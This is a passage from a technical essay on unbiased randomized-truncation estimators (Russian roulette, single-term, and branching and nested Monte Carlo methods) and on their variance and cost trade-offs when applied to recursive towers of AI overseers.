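These two estimators belong to a larger family. *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* lets the weight on each increment depend on its level and the stopping depth. It shows that the result is unbiased if each increment's weight averages 1 over all runs, counting runs that omit the increment as weight 0. A designer could, for example, always compute the first three levels at weight 1 and toss the coin only after that.

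### What the designer has to know or control

The proofs assume conditions that an oversight system would have to arrange. The first is that the designer knows the stopping probabilities. Suppose the designer believes that half of all runs reach level 1, but helpers often time out and only a quarter do. The estimator will multiply $\Delta_1$ by two when it should multiply it by four, so half of that increment will be missing from the average. A hard limit on depth removes all increments beyond the limit. If no run can go deeper than level 10, the estimator is unbiased for $Y_{10}$ and not for $Y$.

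The stopping depth also has to be independent of the answers. Independence fails if an overseer tends to stop on hearing something reassuring, or if helpers answer differently when they know that a run will be short. McLeish shows that the independence requirement can be relaxed to allow more steps when a calculation is still far from its limit. The chance of continuing may depend on the results so far, provided that the estimator divides by the chance that actually applied. A judge who simply stops when satisfied does not meet this condition, because there is no probability to divide by. In a tower, the rule might be to continue for certain after a large change in the answer and to toss a coin after a small one. Each level's weight would then depend on the coin tosses needed to reach it in that run.

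Finally, someone has to compute both $Y_k$ and $Y_{k-1}$ for the same case. In the holiday example, finding $\Delta_2$ requires the top overseer's score both with and without the news about the expedited service. An AI overseer can start afresh for each version, but a person who has heard about the service cannot forget it. A different person could score the version without the news, but two people may disagree for reasons unrelated to depth.

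This kind of noise can ruin the estimator. Suppose every score is randomly 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently each time. Noise alone then makes two scores for neighbouring depths differ by 0.2 half the time, however deep the tower is. At level 10 with a fair coin, the weight is 1,024, so a difference of 0.2 becomes a correction of about 205. The expected sizes of the increments no longer have a finite sum, so the proof fails even though the noise averages out to zero at each depth.

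Glynn and Rhee faced the same problem with Markov chains, which are random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. Two successive states can be far apart no matter how long the chain has been running. They solved this with coupling, which means using the same random numbers to calculate both of the values being compared. In a tower of AI overseers, the depth-$k$ and depth-$(k-1)$ versions would run with the same random seeds, matched by position from the top, so they would differ only in the extra overseers at the bottom. If every overseer passes on only part of any disagreement below, that difference shrinks on its way up. This application to overseers is a new derivation, but the mathematics for a single chain is the same as Glynn and Rhee's.

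Coupling can even make the increments exactly zero. Wei and Murray (2017), in *Markov Chain Truncation for Doubly-Intractable Inference*, run two copies of a chain, one a step behind the other, with shared random numbers. Once the copies reach the same state they stay together, so all later increments are zero. For their chain, the probability that this has happened by step $i$ is at least $1 - 2/(i+1)$, which is 90% at step 19. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (2017) uses such meetings to build an estimator whose sum ends when the two chains meet, without a coin flip to stop it.

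### From random digits to AI

John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam devised random truncation in the 1940s but did not publish it. In 1950, George Forsythe and Richard Leibler described a version for inverting matrices and credited the two men with the idea. If the powers of a matrix $A$ shrink fast enough, the inverse of $I - A$ is the infinite sum $I + A + A^2 + \dots$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A random walk that stops at a random time can sample the terms of this sum. In the simplest case, the worked chain above, the overseers solve $x = 0.4 + 0.5x$, which gives $x = 0.4/(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$.

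Forsythe and Leibler thought their method best suited a person with a table of random digits and no calculating machine. *Monte Carlo Matrix Calculation with Punched Card Machines* (1951) adapted it to an IBM tabulator. This version required the matrix of absolute values of $A$'s entries to have its largest eigenvalue below 1. This is the matrix counterpart of the condition that the absolute values of the increments have a finite sum.

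The name "Russian roulette" comes from particle simulations. Herman Kahn described the technique in a 1955 account of particle diffusion, again crediting von Neumann and Ulam. When a simulated particle is unlikely to affect the result much, the program stops tracking it with some known probability. If the program keeps the particle, it gives it more weight to make up for the ones it dropped. *Monte Carlo* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) listed this among the ways to make a simulation more efficient, and physicists later used it to simulate neutrons.

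Computer graphics has a regress much like the one in recursive oversight. The brightness of a wall depends on the light from other surfaces, whose brightness depends on further surfaces, and so on. James Arvo and David Kirk introduced Russian roulette to ray tracing in 1990. The program follows paths of light from surface to surface, stops some at random, and gives more weight to those that continue. The technique is now common in rendering software. An image averages many paths, so it can tolerate noise in each one, but an overseer may have only one run in which to judge an answer.

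Statisticians later rediscovered the technique as a general way to remove bias. McLeish tested it on finding roots of equations, numerical integration, and pricing a stock option under a model in which the stock's volatility also varies at random. In one of the option tests, a million runs gave an average of 34.985, with a standard error of 0.011, compared with an accepted price of about 35.000.

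Rhee and Glynn (2012), in *A New Approach to Unbiased Estimation for SDE's*, applied randomized truncation to stochastic differential equations, which describe quantities that change continuously under random shocks. A computer can only approximate these in small time steps, and each level of their sum halves the step. In a test problem with a known answer of 0.104506, they aimed for an error of 1%, and the average of 100 repetitions was 0.104500. Each repetition used about 291,000 random numbers. Multilevel Monte Carlo, which adds up estimated increments to a fixed depth and accepts a small bias, needed about 94,000 and had a slightly smaller error. Rhee and Glynn had barely tuned their method, so the gap may overstate the extra computation needed to remove the bias completely. Rhee and Glynn (2015), in *Unbiased Estimation with Square Root Convergence for SDE Models*, extended the approach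 to a more general class of these equations. They also used it to estimate long-run averages of Markov chains without running a chain forever.

In Bayesian statistics, Lyne and colleagues used random truncation for models whose probabilities contain a constant that would take too much computation to calculate. They checked it on a 10 × 10 grid of magnetic spins, small enough to calculate exactly. Their estimate of the average interaction strength was 0.2004, compared with 0.2008 from the exact method.

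The results in machine learning are more mixed. Potapczynski and colleagues applied the Russian roulette estimator to the equation solver described above. For the same expected computing time, its predictions were at least as good as the truncated solver's. They also applied the single-term estimator to a different approximation, built from random features of the data, where the extra variance slowed training. They attributed the difference mainly to the increments shrinking exponentially for the equation solver but slowly for the random features.

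## When does the estimate have finite variance at finite cost?

A single unbiased estimate can be far off, so accuracy requires averaging many runs. If one run has variance $V$ and average cost $C$, a budget $B$ allows about $B/C$ runs, and their average has variance $VC/B$. When $V$ and $C$ are both finite, quadrupling the budget halves the typical error. But making deep runs rarer lowers $C$ and raises $V$.

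### Variance and cost

Let $e_k = E[(Y_k - Y)^2]$ be the average squared error of the depth-$k$ answer, and let $e_{-1} = E[Y^2]$. In a theorem restated by Zheng, Pan and Wang (2023), in *Optimal distributions for randomized unbiased estimators with an infinite horizon*, Rhee and Glynn give the second moment of the Russian roulette estimator, which is the average of its square:

$$E[Z^2] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{e_{k-1} - e_k}{P(N \ge k)} .$$

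Subtracting the square of the average gives the variance. If level $k$ adds a cost $t_k$, the average cost of a run is

$$C = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} t_k \, P(N \ge k) .$$

The same probability appears in the denominator of one sum and the numerator of the other. Rhee and Glynn's condition for an unbiased estimate with finite variance is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{e_{k-1}}{P(N \ge k)} < \infty ,$$

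so the chance of reaching a level must not fall too fast compared with the squared error that remains there.

The single-term estimator has the same conflict between variance and cost. Its correction $\Delta_K/q_K$ has second moment $\sum E[\Delta_k^2]/q_k$ and average cost $\sum c_k q_k$, where $c_k$ is the cost of computing both $Y_k$ and $Y_{k-1}$.

In the chain from the previous section, the error at depth $k$ is $0.4/2^k$, so the squared error falls by a factor of four per level. If $P(N \ge k) = r^k$, each term in the variance sum is $1/(4r)$ times the one before. The sum is finite only if $r$ is above 1/4, and it then gives

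$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \frac{0.64\,(1-r)}{4r-1} .$$

For the single-term estimator, let $q_k = (1-r)r^{k-1}$, which has the same threshold:

| $r$ | Russian roulette: variance | Average depth | Single term: variance | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.24 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.43 |
| 0.2 | infinite | 0.25 | infinite | 1.25 |

Reducing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.3 shortens the average run by just over half a level and makes the Russian roulette variance seven times as large. In general, if each level multiplies the error by $a$, $r$ must exceed $a^2$ for the variance to be finite. A chain that removes a tenth of its error at each level needs $r$ above 0.81, which means an average depth of more than four.

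When every level takes the same amount of work, the average work is finite for any continuation probability $r$ below 1. When the work grows with each level, the upper limit on $r$ is lower. In the stochastic differential equations that Rhee and Glynn studied in 2012, each level doubles the work, so $r$ must be below 1/2. Their numerical scheme divided the squared error by four at each level, so finite variance required $r$ above 1/4, and they chose about 0.35. If each level had only halved the squared error, no $r$ would have given both finite variance and finite average work.

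### How fast the increments have to shrink

In *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums*, Alex Beatson and Ryan Adams study the single-term estimator when the computation needed to reach level $n$ is proportional to $n$. They prove that if the increments shrink geometrically, so that $|\Delta_n|$ is at most a constant times $a^n$ for some $a$ below 1, choosing levels with probability proportional to $a^n$ gives finite variance and finite average computation. Both guarantees therefore hold for any contraction that is a single chain.

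If the increments are only known to shrink like $1/n^p$, Beatson and Adams choose levels with probability proportional to $1/n^{p+1/2}$. Their bounds on variance and cost stay finite only if $p$ is above 3/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why a better choice of probabilities cannot help when the increments are exactly this large:

$$\left(\sum_n n\,q_n\right)\left(\sum_n \frac{\Delta_n^2}{q_n}\right) \;\ge\; \left(\sum_n \sqrt{n}\,|\Delta_n|\right)^2 .$$

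The left side is the average cost times the second moment, and the right side is the square of the sum of $n^{1/2-p}$, which is infinite when $p$ is 3/2 or less. With increments of $1/n^2$, the average level is about 1.9 and the second moment is about 3.5. With increments of $1/n^{1.25}$, the limiting answer exists and the estimator is unbiased, but either its variance or its average cost must be infinite.

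*SUMO* (Luo, Beatson and colleagues, 2020) is a borderline case from machine learning. It estimates the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a piece of data, using approximations that improve with more samples. Luo and colleagues could prove only that the average squared increment (in the gradient used for training) shrinks at least as fast as $1/k^2$. The best stopping rule for that rate has $P(N \ge k) = 1/k$, which makes the average number of terms $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, an infinite sum. They kept this rule for the first 80 levels and set the continuation probability to 0.9 after that, which reduced the average to about five terms. They had no proof that the variance was finite, though in a toy problem the increments shrank faster than their bound. Chopin, Crucinio and Singh (2024), in *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions*,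 left SUMO out of their comparisons, saying that its variance is infinite.

### Choosing between the two estimators

Which estimator is better depends on how the increments are correlated. Beatson and Adams show that Russian roulette has the lowest variance in their family of estimators if the increments are uncorrelated. A run that reaches a deep level has already computed the shallower ones, and using them all reduces the noise. If the increments may be correlated in the worst way, the single-term estimator is the safest choice, because large increments with the same sign cannot add up in one run.

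Increments pile up this way in the halving chain, because they are all positive, and the single-term estimator does better there. Russian roulette does better in the holiday example. Its variance with a fair coin is 0.44, while the single-term estimator's is 2.43 if it picks each level with equal probability and 1.35 with the probabilities that minimize its variance. Russian roulette has the lower variance because the rebuttal about the expedited passport nearly cancels the objection, and any run that reaches the rebuttal also includes the objection. Oversight in which critics answer critics is probably more like the holiday example than the halving chain.

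The single-term estimator can require less computation, however. Beatson and Adams assume that computing one approximation does most of the work for the next. In a chain of overseers, a new answer at the bottom may make every overseer above reconsider. Finding every answer from depth 0 to depth $N$ then takes $(N+1)(N+2)/2$ overseer runs instead of $N+1$. With a fair coin, the average is four runs instead of two. A designer can reduce the repetition by skipping levels, for example treating depths 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 as the whole sequence. The increments between those depths still add up to the same limit.

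### What infinite variance looks like

Infinite variance is hard to notice from a sample. In the halving chain with $r = 0.2$, a run that stops immediately gives 0.4, as it would with any $r$. A run that stops at depth 2 gives 3.9, one at depth 4 gives 25.8, and one at depth 6 gives 162.5. The average over all runs is still 0.8.

If a developer does 1,000 runs, there is a 73% chance that none of them reaches depth 5. In that case the average will probably be near 0.77, with a standard error of about 0.04, and the developer will have no reason to worry. But about one such batch in 16 contains a run that reaches depth 6, and that run alone adds at least 0.16 to the average, or four times that standard error. A longer test does not clearly expose the problem either, because the sample variance is typically about 2 after a thousand runs and about 8 after a million, and a developer could mistake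 such slow growth for chance.

Error bars can be unreliable even when the variance is finite. With $r = 0.3$ the true variance is 2.24, but the average fourth power of the estimate is infinite for any $r$ below about 0.40, so the variance computed from a sample can jump when a deep run occurs. If the variance is infinite, averaging any number of runs leaves it infinite. Capping the largest results makes the variance finite but brings back some of the bias that the method was supposed to remove.

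The cost can also have infinite variance, even when its average is finite. Chopin and colleagues compared their method with an earlier estimator that doubles its number of samples at each level and continues with probability 0.4. The number of samples has a finite average because $2 \times 0.4$ is below 1, but infinite variance because $4 \times 0.4$ is above 1. In another of their experiments, the earlier method used 12 samples on average with a variance of 22,400, while theirs used 10 with a variance of 90. An oversight system with a finite average cost could similarly face an occasional case that takes as much computation as thousands of others.

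### Comparison with a fixed depth

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Expected Cumulative Discounted Cost*, calculate the largest weight variance can have, relative to squared bias, for a random depth to still be preferable to a fixed one. This weight is the squared bias of the fixed-depth estimate divided by the extra variance of the random-depth estimate, when both use the same amount of computation on average. Averaging $n$ runs divides the variance by $n$ and doesn't change the bias, which is equivalent to giving variance a weight of $1/n$.

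In the halving chain, a fair coin uses as many levels on average as always stopping at depth 1. The fixed depth has a squared bias of 0.04 and the coin adds a variance of 0.32, so the threshold is 1/8, and the coin has the smaller mean squared error when averaged over more than eight runs. But eight runs use 16 levels in total, counting depth 0 as one, and the same 16 levels are enough for a single run to depth 15, where the error is about 0.00001. Going deeper is therefore much better than repeating if the overseers are deterministic, each level takes the same amount of work, and there is only one question to answer.

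Randomization is more useful when the answers would vary even at unlimited depth. Suppose a developer wants an AI system's average score over a large set of tasks. The limit answer is 0.6 on half the tasks and 1.0 on the rest, and stopping at depth $k$ makes every score too low by $0.4/2^k$. The developer needs to sample many tasks whether or not the depth is random, and a fixed depth makes the same error on all of them, so averaging does not reduce it.

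The best stopping rule in Rhee and Glynn's sense minimizes variance times cost. It goes to some minimum depth $m$ for certain, and beyond that

$$P(N \ge k) = \sqrt{\frac{e_{k-1}-e_k}{t_k} \cdot \frac{T_m}{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - e_m}} ,$$

where $T_m$ is the cost of reaching depth $m$. For the set of tasks, this rule always computes depth 2, continues to depth 3 with probability 0.87, and then tosses a fair coin for each further level. A run uses 4.7 levels on average and has a variance of 0.047. Tossing the coin from the start uses 2 levels and has a variance of 0.36, which makes it about three times less efficient.

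The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for several budgets. The figures for random depths are calculated by setting the number of runs to the budget divided by the average cost per run.

| Budget in levels | Best fixed depth | Its error | Tuned random depth | Fair coin from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.245 |
| 120 | 5 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
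| 1,200 | 6 | 0.0165 | 0.0137 | 0.0245 |
| 12,000 | 8 | 0.0057 | 0.0043 | 0.0077 |

The tuned rule overtakes the best fixed depth at a budget somewhere between 12 and 120 levels, but its advantage is modest. The plain coin does so only when the budget reaches about a billion levels. These numbers come from an invented example in which the increments are the same on every task, so a developer who knew that could measure them once and correct every score. With real overseers the increments would vary, and either randomized truncation or a fixed depth could do better.

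A small known bias is therefore preferable if the budget is small, if the answer is needed only once, or if there is a reliable bound on the error at a depth the budget allows. The contraction bound provides such a bound when the constant $c$ is known. An unbiased estimate is more attractive when a system will average many judgments and nobody knows how large their shared error is.

Multilevel Monte Carlo, which has a small bias, is an intermediate option. In the test problem described earlier, it needed about a third as much work as the unbiased method. The two methods were more evenly matched in Rhee and Glynn's second test, on a process often used to model interest rates. For an intended error of 1%, the unbiased method used about 564,000 random numbers and multilevel Monte Carlo used about 1,099,000, but the actual error of multilevel Monte Carlo was about a third smaller.

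### Setting the stopping rule

The simplest remedy for high variance is to go to a minimum depth before any coin toss, and theory supports it well. Cui and colleagues study work that accumulates continuously over time and find that the rule with the smallest product of variance and work always includes a minimum. If the contributions fade exponentially and the budget per run is above a threshold, any further increase should go entirely into raising the minimum. Luo and colleagues likewise compute a set number of terms every time and randomize only the rest. However, a minimum depth cannot make an infinite variance finite, because whether the variance is finite depends on the deepest levels.

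The best rule also depends on quantities the designer has to estimate, such as the size of each increment. Zheng and colleagues reduce this work by assuming the increments eventually shrink at a steady rate. The rule for the deep levels then follows a simple formula, and in their experiments a pilot study of a few levels was usually enough.

He and Zheng (2026), in *Error analysis and optimal sample allocation for randomized unbiased estimation*, calculate how much efficiency the single-term estimator loses to the remaining estimation error. With a fixed number of levels, the average loss falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of pilot samples. The loss is small because variance times cost is nearly flat around its minimum, so slightly wrong probabilities barely increase it. In their experiments, dividing the pilot samples unevenly between levels lost much less efficiency than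 giving each level the same number. For infinitely many levels, they again assume a steady rate of shrinkage.

Chopin and colleagues give the most practical advice, for a related problem in which the terms come from the Taylor series of a function such as $\log x$. Their series expands around a chosen point $x_0$ and uses random samples with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. They prove that the variance is finite if the continuation probability is above

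$$\beta^2 = \frac{(m - x_0)^2 + \sigma^2}{x_0^2} .$$

This is the $r > a^2$ rule with an allowance for noisy samples. To apply it, they estimate $m$ and $\sigma^2$ from a pilot run of $n_0$ samples and choose $x_0$ with a safety margin found by resampling the pilot data. They then make the average random depth at least $n_0$. They argue that if the pilot run needs that many samples to be trustworthy, it makes little sense to use fewer for the estimate itself, and that hoping to use the method on a low budget is "illusory".

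They also reduce variance by averaging within each run. A run that stops at depth $R$ has drawn $R$ samples, but the standard estimator uses only the first $k$ of them for term $k$. Their "cycling" version averages over every set of $k$ consecutive samples, wrapping around at the end. Its variance falls toward zero as the average depth grows, but the standard estimator's variance generally does not. In a test on a network model with an average depth of 10, variance times cost was 24 with cycling and 61 without. A tower could similarly repeat its shallow levels, which take little compute, whenever a run reaches deep ones, although nobody appears to have tried this.

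Chopin and colleagues warn that tuning with a pilot run, however large, cannot guarantee finite variance, because there is always some chance that the pilot underestimates $\beta^2$. In a 20-dimensional version of one of their test problems, the samples were so noisy that finite variance would have required an average depth far above 100 million. In a tower of overseers, a pilot to depth 5 also misses everything after the first five increments. If the overseers agree more and more closely down to depth 5 and then find a consideration that reopens the question, the continuation probability chosen from the pilot will be too low, and the problem may go unnoticed until a run produces one enormous correction.

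## What changes when each overseer consults several others?

When every overseer consults $b$ others, each level of the tree is $b$ times as large as the one above, and rare deep runs can account for most of the consultations as well as most of the variance. The methods below come from finance, physics and control theory, and applying them to overseers is new.

### The error must shrink faster than the tree grows

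Suppose that the average squared increment shrinks in proportion to $s^k$ and that a run reaches level $k$ with probability $r^k$. As in a chain, the variance is finite only if $r$ is above $s$. But level $k$ now contributes $(br)^k$ to the average number of overseers, so the average cost is finite only if $r$ is below $1/b$. Some $r$ meets both conditions only if

$$s\,b < 1 .$$

No other distribution of stopping depths avoids this. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for chains still applies, but the sum in the bound is now $\sum (sb)^{k/2}$, which is infinite when $sb$ is at least 1. Skipping every second depth does not help either, because it replaces $s$ and $b$ with $s^2$ and $b^2$, whose product is also at least 1.

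If the error of a numerical score halves at each level, $s$ is 1/4 and each overseer can consult up to three others. For a yes/no verdict, coded as 1 or 0, any change is an increment of size 1, so the average squared increment is the probability that the verdict changes. If this probability halves at each level, $s$ is 1/2 and each overseer can consult only one other.

| Each level multiplies the error, or the chance of a flip, by | Most helpers for a numerical score | Most helpers for a yes/no verdict |
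|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 9 |

Even when $sb$ is below 1, branching can greatly increase the number of overseers a run uses. If each overseer in the halving chain instead reports 0.4 plus half the average score of three helpers, the depth-$k$ answers don't change, so the variance at $r = 0.3$ is still 2.24. But the average run now uses 10 overseers instead of 1.4, and starting each shallower tree afresh would raise that average to about 14.

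Nearly half of the average of 10 overseers per run comes from level 7 or deeper. Only about one run in 4,600 gets that far, and it uses at least 3,280 overseers. A pilot of 1,000 runs has an 80% chance of including no such runs, and the average measured in the pilot would then be near 5.

### Following one helper at random

The constraint disappears if every overseer takes a fixed weighted average. Suppose an overseer judging a holiday gives a weight of 0.25 to the helper who checks the passport, 0.15 to the one who checks the climate and 0.10 to the one who checks the price. The overseer can ask one of them at random, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, instead of asking all three, and give the reply their combined weight of 0.5. Each helper's average influence stays the same. If the helpers also choose this way, a run follows a single path through the tree.

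Von Neumann and Ulam's random walk for linear equations works this way. Let $x_i$ be the answer to question $i$, and suppose that

$$x_i = c_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j ,$$

where $c_i$ is the overseer's own contribution and $A_{ij}$ is the weight on helper $j$. The walk moves from question $i$ to question $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, and otherwise stops. A path through questions $i_0, i_1, i_2, \dots$ gives the estimate

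$$Z = c_{i_0} + \frac{A_{i_0 i_1}}{p_{i_0 i_1}}\,c_{i_1} + \frac{A_{i_0 i_1}A_{i_1 i_2}}{p_{i_0 i_1}\,p_{i_1 i_2}}\,c_{i_2} + \dots ,$$

which ends where the walk stops. Suppose that every overseer's weights are positive and add up to $a$, and that the walk chooses helpers in proportion to their weights. The variance is then finite if $r$ is above $a^2$, as in a chain, and the number of helpers does not matter. Disagreement among the helpers adds some variance but cannot make it infinite. In the ten-level HCH described earlier, a run would use at most ten people instead of 1,111,111,111.

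This works only if overseers state their own contribution separately and fix the weights before they hear any replies. People often don't judge this way. For example, a passport that arrives too late rules out a trip however good the weather is, so the weight given to the weather depends on what the helper who checks the passport says. A debate also follows one path, but the debaters choose it.

### Why maxima and thresholds cause bias

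Suppose three reviewers put the risk of a plan at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the overseer uses the highest estimate. The right answer is 0.9, but following one reviewer at random gives 0.6 on average. Asking all three solves the problem only if their reports are exact. In a randomized tower, each report is a noisy estimate, and a function of an average generally differs from the average of the function. If two reviewers both have a limit answer of 0.5 but independently report 0 or 1 with equal probability, the larger limit answer is 0.5, while the larger report averages 0.75.

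Thresholds have the same problem. The procedure in an earlier example reports 0.15 or 1.15 with equal probability, which is unbiased for the limit answer of 0.65. An overseer who approves any trip that scores above 0.5 should approve this one every time, but would reject it half the time. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) deals with this bias in finance, where the threshold applies to an expected value that must be estimated by simulation.

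Products are an exception, because the average of the product of two independent estimates is the product of their averages. An overseer who needs the square of an answer can therefore ask two independent helpers the same question and multiply their replies.

This also helps with some yes/no rules. If the limit verdicts $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all 0 or 1, the larger of $x$ and $y$ equals $x + y - xy$, and the majority verdict of all three equals $xy + xz + yz - 2xyz$. Independent unbiased estimates can replace the verdicts in these formulas without causing bias, even if the estimates are not 0 or 1. But the overseer has to consult every helper whose estimate appears in a product, so the run branches again.

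### A tree that branches at random

Suppose each overseer's score is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the product of two helpers' scores. Starting from a default of 0, the depth-$k$ answers are 0.5, 0.6, 0.644, 0.666 and so on. They approach 0.691, the smaller solution of

$$u = c + a u^2, \qquad c = 0.5, \quad a = 0.4 .$$

The other solution, 1.809, is not a valid score.

To randomize this tree, each overseer flips a separate coin. With probability $q$, it consults two independent helpers and reports the product of their replies times $a/q$. Otherwise, it consults nobody and reports $c/(1-q)$. The weights cancel the probabilities on average, so the expected report satisfies the equation for $u$. The forum comment suggested a similar method, with a coin flip for each sub-question but no reweighting.

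Each overseer consults $2q$ helpers on average. The expected number of overseers is therefore $1 + 2q + (2q)^2 + \dots = 1/(1-2q)$, which is finite if $q$ is below 1/2. The second moment $M$ has to satisfy

$$M = \frac{c^2}{1-q} + \frac{a^2}{q}\,M^2 .$$

This equation has a real solution only if $q(1-q)$ is at least $4a^2c^2 = 0.16$, which means that $q$ must be at least 0.2.

| Branching probability $q$ | Average number of overseers | Variance |
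|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.093 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 0.051 |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.148 |
| 0.19 | 1.61 | infinite |

The variance is zero at $q \approx 0.276$, where every run returns 0.691, but a designer would have to know the answer already to choose that value. Lowering $q$ from 0.20 to 0.19 uses about 0.05 fewer overseers per run and makes the variance infinite.

The method can also fail for every $q$ even though the tower has a limit. Suppose that agreement between the helpers counts against an answer, so that $u = 0.5 - 0.8u^2$. The depth-$k$ answers are 0.5, 0.3, 0.428 and so on, approaching 0.383. But if the average absolute size of the estimate were finite, it would satisfy $A = 0.5 + 0.8A^2$. This equation has no real solution, so the average absolute size is infinite and the estimate has no well-defined average.

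Stopping the whole tree at one random depth still works if the overseers are deterministic. Each level multiplies the error by about 0.61, so $s$ is about 0.375. With two helpers per overseer, any $r$ between 0.375 and 0.5 keeps both the variance and the average amount of computation finite.

### Branching diffusions

The same idea can solve differential equations that contain powers of the unknown quantity. *Branching diffusion representation of semilinear PDEs and Monte Carlo approximation* (Henry-Labordère, Oudjane and colleagues, 2016) follows a particle that moves randomly and splits at random times. A squared term becomes a product of estimates from two independent copies of the particle, like the two helpers above. The method is for problems with a time limit and works only if that time is short or the nonlinear terms are small.

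A simple example without movement shows why the time has to be short. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, it becomes infinite at time 1. With exponentially distributed splitting times, the estimator's variance is finite only up to about time 0.80, even at the best splitting rate. *Generalised multilevel Picard approximations* (Giles, Jentzen and Welti, 2019) reports that simulations suggest branching methods stop working when the time horizon or the starting values are not small.

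Oversight may have no natural time limit, but some questions are simple enough to check directly. *Branching diffusion representation of semi-linear elliptic PDEs and estimation using Monte Carlo* (Agarwal and Claisse, 2018) studies a version in which a particle stops when it reaches the edge of a region. In a tower, the edge would be the questions an overseer can answer without help.

Agarwal and Claisse assume that the branching eventually dies out. It is certain to do so if each particle has at most one successor on average, except when every particle has exactly one. In a small region the average can be higher, because particles soon reach the edge. Similarly, overseers could consult more helpers if most questions were only a few steps from something they could check.

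Even when every run ends, the average number of overseers can be infinite, as it is with $q = 0.5$ in the example above.

### Randomizing the number of helpers

Many rules for combining answers are neither averages nor products. Yasa Syed and Guanyang Wang handle a much wider class in *Optimal randomized multilevel Monte Carlo for repeatedly nested expectations*. They fix the depth at $D$ and randomize how many helpers each overseer consults. Let $g$ be the rule that turns the helpers' average reply into the overseer's score. In terms of overseers, their procedure is as follows:

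1. The overseer draws a random case, such as a possible travel date, and passes it down with the cases drawn above it.
2. An overseer at depth $D$ scores the case directly.
3. Any other overseer starts with one helper and keeps doubling the number as long as a coin with probability $r$ comes up heads. After $n$ doublings there are $2^n$ helpers, each of whom runs the whole procedure independently from the next level down.
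4. The overseer applies $g$ to the average of all the replies. The overseer then splits the replies into two halves, applies $g$ to the average of each half, and subtracts the mean of these two results.
5. The overseer divides the difference by $(1-r)r^n$, the probability of $n$ doublings, and reports the result. With only one helper there is nothing to subtract.

Each half contains $2^{n-1}$ replies, so step 4 gives, on average, the change in the score when the number of helpers doubles from $2^{n-1}$ to $2^n$. These changes add up to the score for infinitely many helpers, whose average reply would be exact. Each overseer therefore gives the level above the unbiased estimate that level needs.

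Statisticians call the difference in step 4 antithetic. The difference is zero if $g$ is linear. Suppose instead that $g$ squares its input and two helpers reply 0.5 and 0.9. The square of the average is 0.49 and the average of the squares is 0.53, so the difference is −0.04. For any smooth rule, the difference depends on the square of the gap between the two halves, so the average squared difference shrinks by a factor of four with each doubling. The constraint for trees applies again, with $s = 1/4$ and $b = 2$, so $r$ must be between 1/4 and 1/2.

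The maximum is not smooth, because it has a kink where a different input becomes the larger one. Near a kink, the difference can be as large as the gap itself, and its average square may only halve with each doubling, which makes $sb$ equal to 1, just too large. For rules of this kind, Syed and Wang prove that the estimate is still unbiased and takes a finite amount of computation on average. They cannot guarantee finite variance, only that the average of $|Z|^p$ is finite for powers $p$ slightly below 2.

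Their theorems assume that the rule has no jumps, so they don't cover thresholds. An overseer whose score changes gradually with the evidence is therefore easier to handle than one who goes by the worst report, and one who applies a threshold is harder to handle than either.

For finite variance under smooth rules with $D$ nestings, the theorem also requires the average of the $2^{D+1}$-th power of the bottom scores to be finite (the 32nd power when $D$ is 4). Scores between 0 and 1 always meet this condition, but the reweighted estimates above them can be far outside that range, so $r$ has to be higher at deeper levels. It must be above 0.25 at the top level, above 0.397, 0.453 and 0.477 at the next three, and below 0.5 at every level.

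The average number of bottom-level scores needed is the product of $(1-r)/(1-2r)$ over all levels above the bottom. Within the allowed ranges, this number must exceed 1.5 for one nesting, 4.4 for two, 25 for three and 295 for four. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a choice that needs fewer scores could also work.

Syed and Wang tested the method on two nested sine functions with a known answer. Ten times as much work reduced the average squared error by a factor of about nine. Plain nested sampling, which uses a fixed number of samples at each level, reduced it by a factor of only two or three.

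They also priced a financial option that its holder can exercise on several dates. Its value on each date is the larger of the payoff from exercising it and the expected value of waiting, so the rule has a kink. Five million runs gave a standard error of 0.008 with three nestings and 0.065 with four, while the average number of samples per run rose from 14 to 47.

Plain nested sampling gave higher prices with four nestings, 2.357 and 2.393 compared with 2.284, and used over 200 times as much computation. Syed and Wang attribute the difference to the upward bias from taking a maximum. The bias exists in theory, but the gaps are less than twice their standard error, so the test gives little evidence of its size.

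### Why the depth is fixed

Syed and Wang's procedure removes the error from consulting too few helpers, but not the error from stopping at depth $D$. A natural extension would be to draw $D$ at random as well and reweight the changes from one depth to the next, but the minimum computation described above makes this difficult. Each additional level of nesting multiplies that minimum by about twice the previous factor, so it grows faster than $b^D$ for any fixed $b$. If the changes shrank only by a constant factor at each depth, either the variance or the average computation would be infinite.

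Syed and Wang acknowledge that their method is impractical for large $D$. They suggest that if the influence of deep levels is known to fade exponentially, one could stop at a depth proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. An oversight designer would need evidence of that fading, and stopping there would still leave a small bias.

### Accepting some bias

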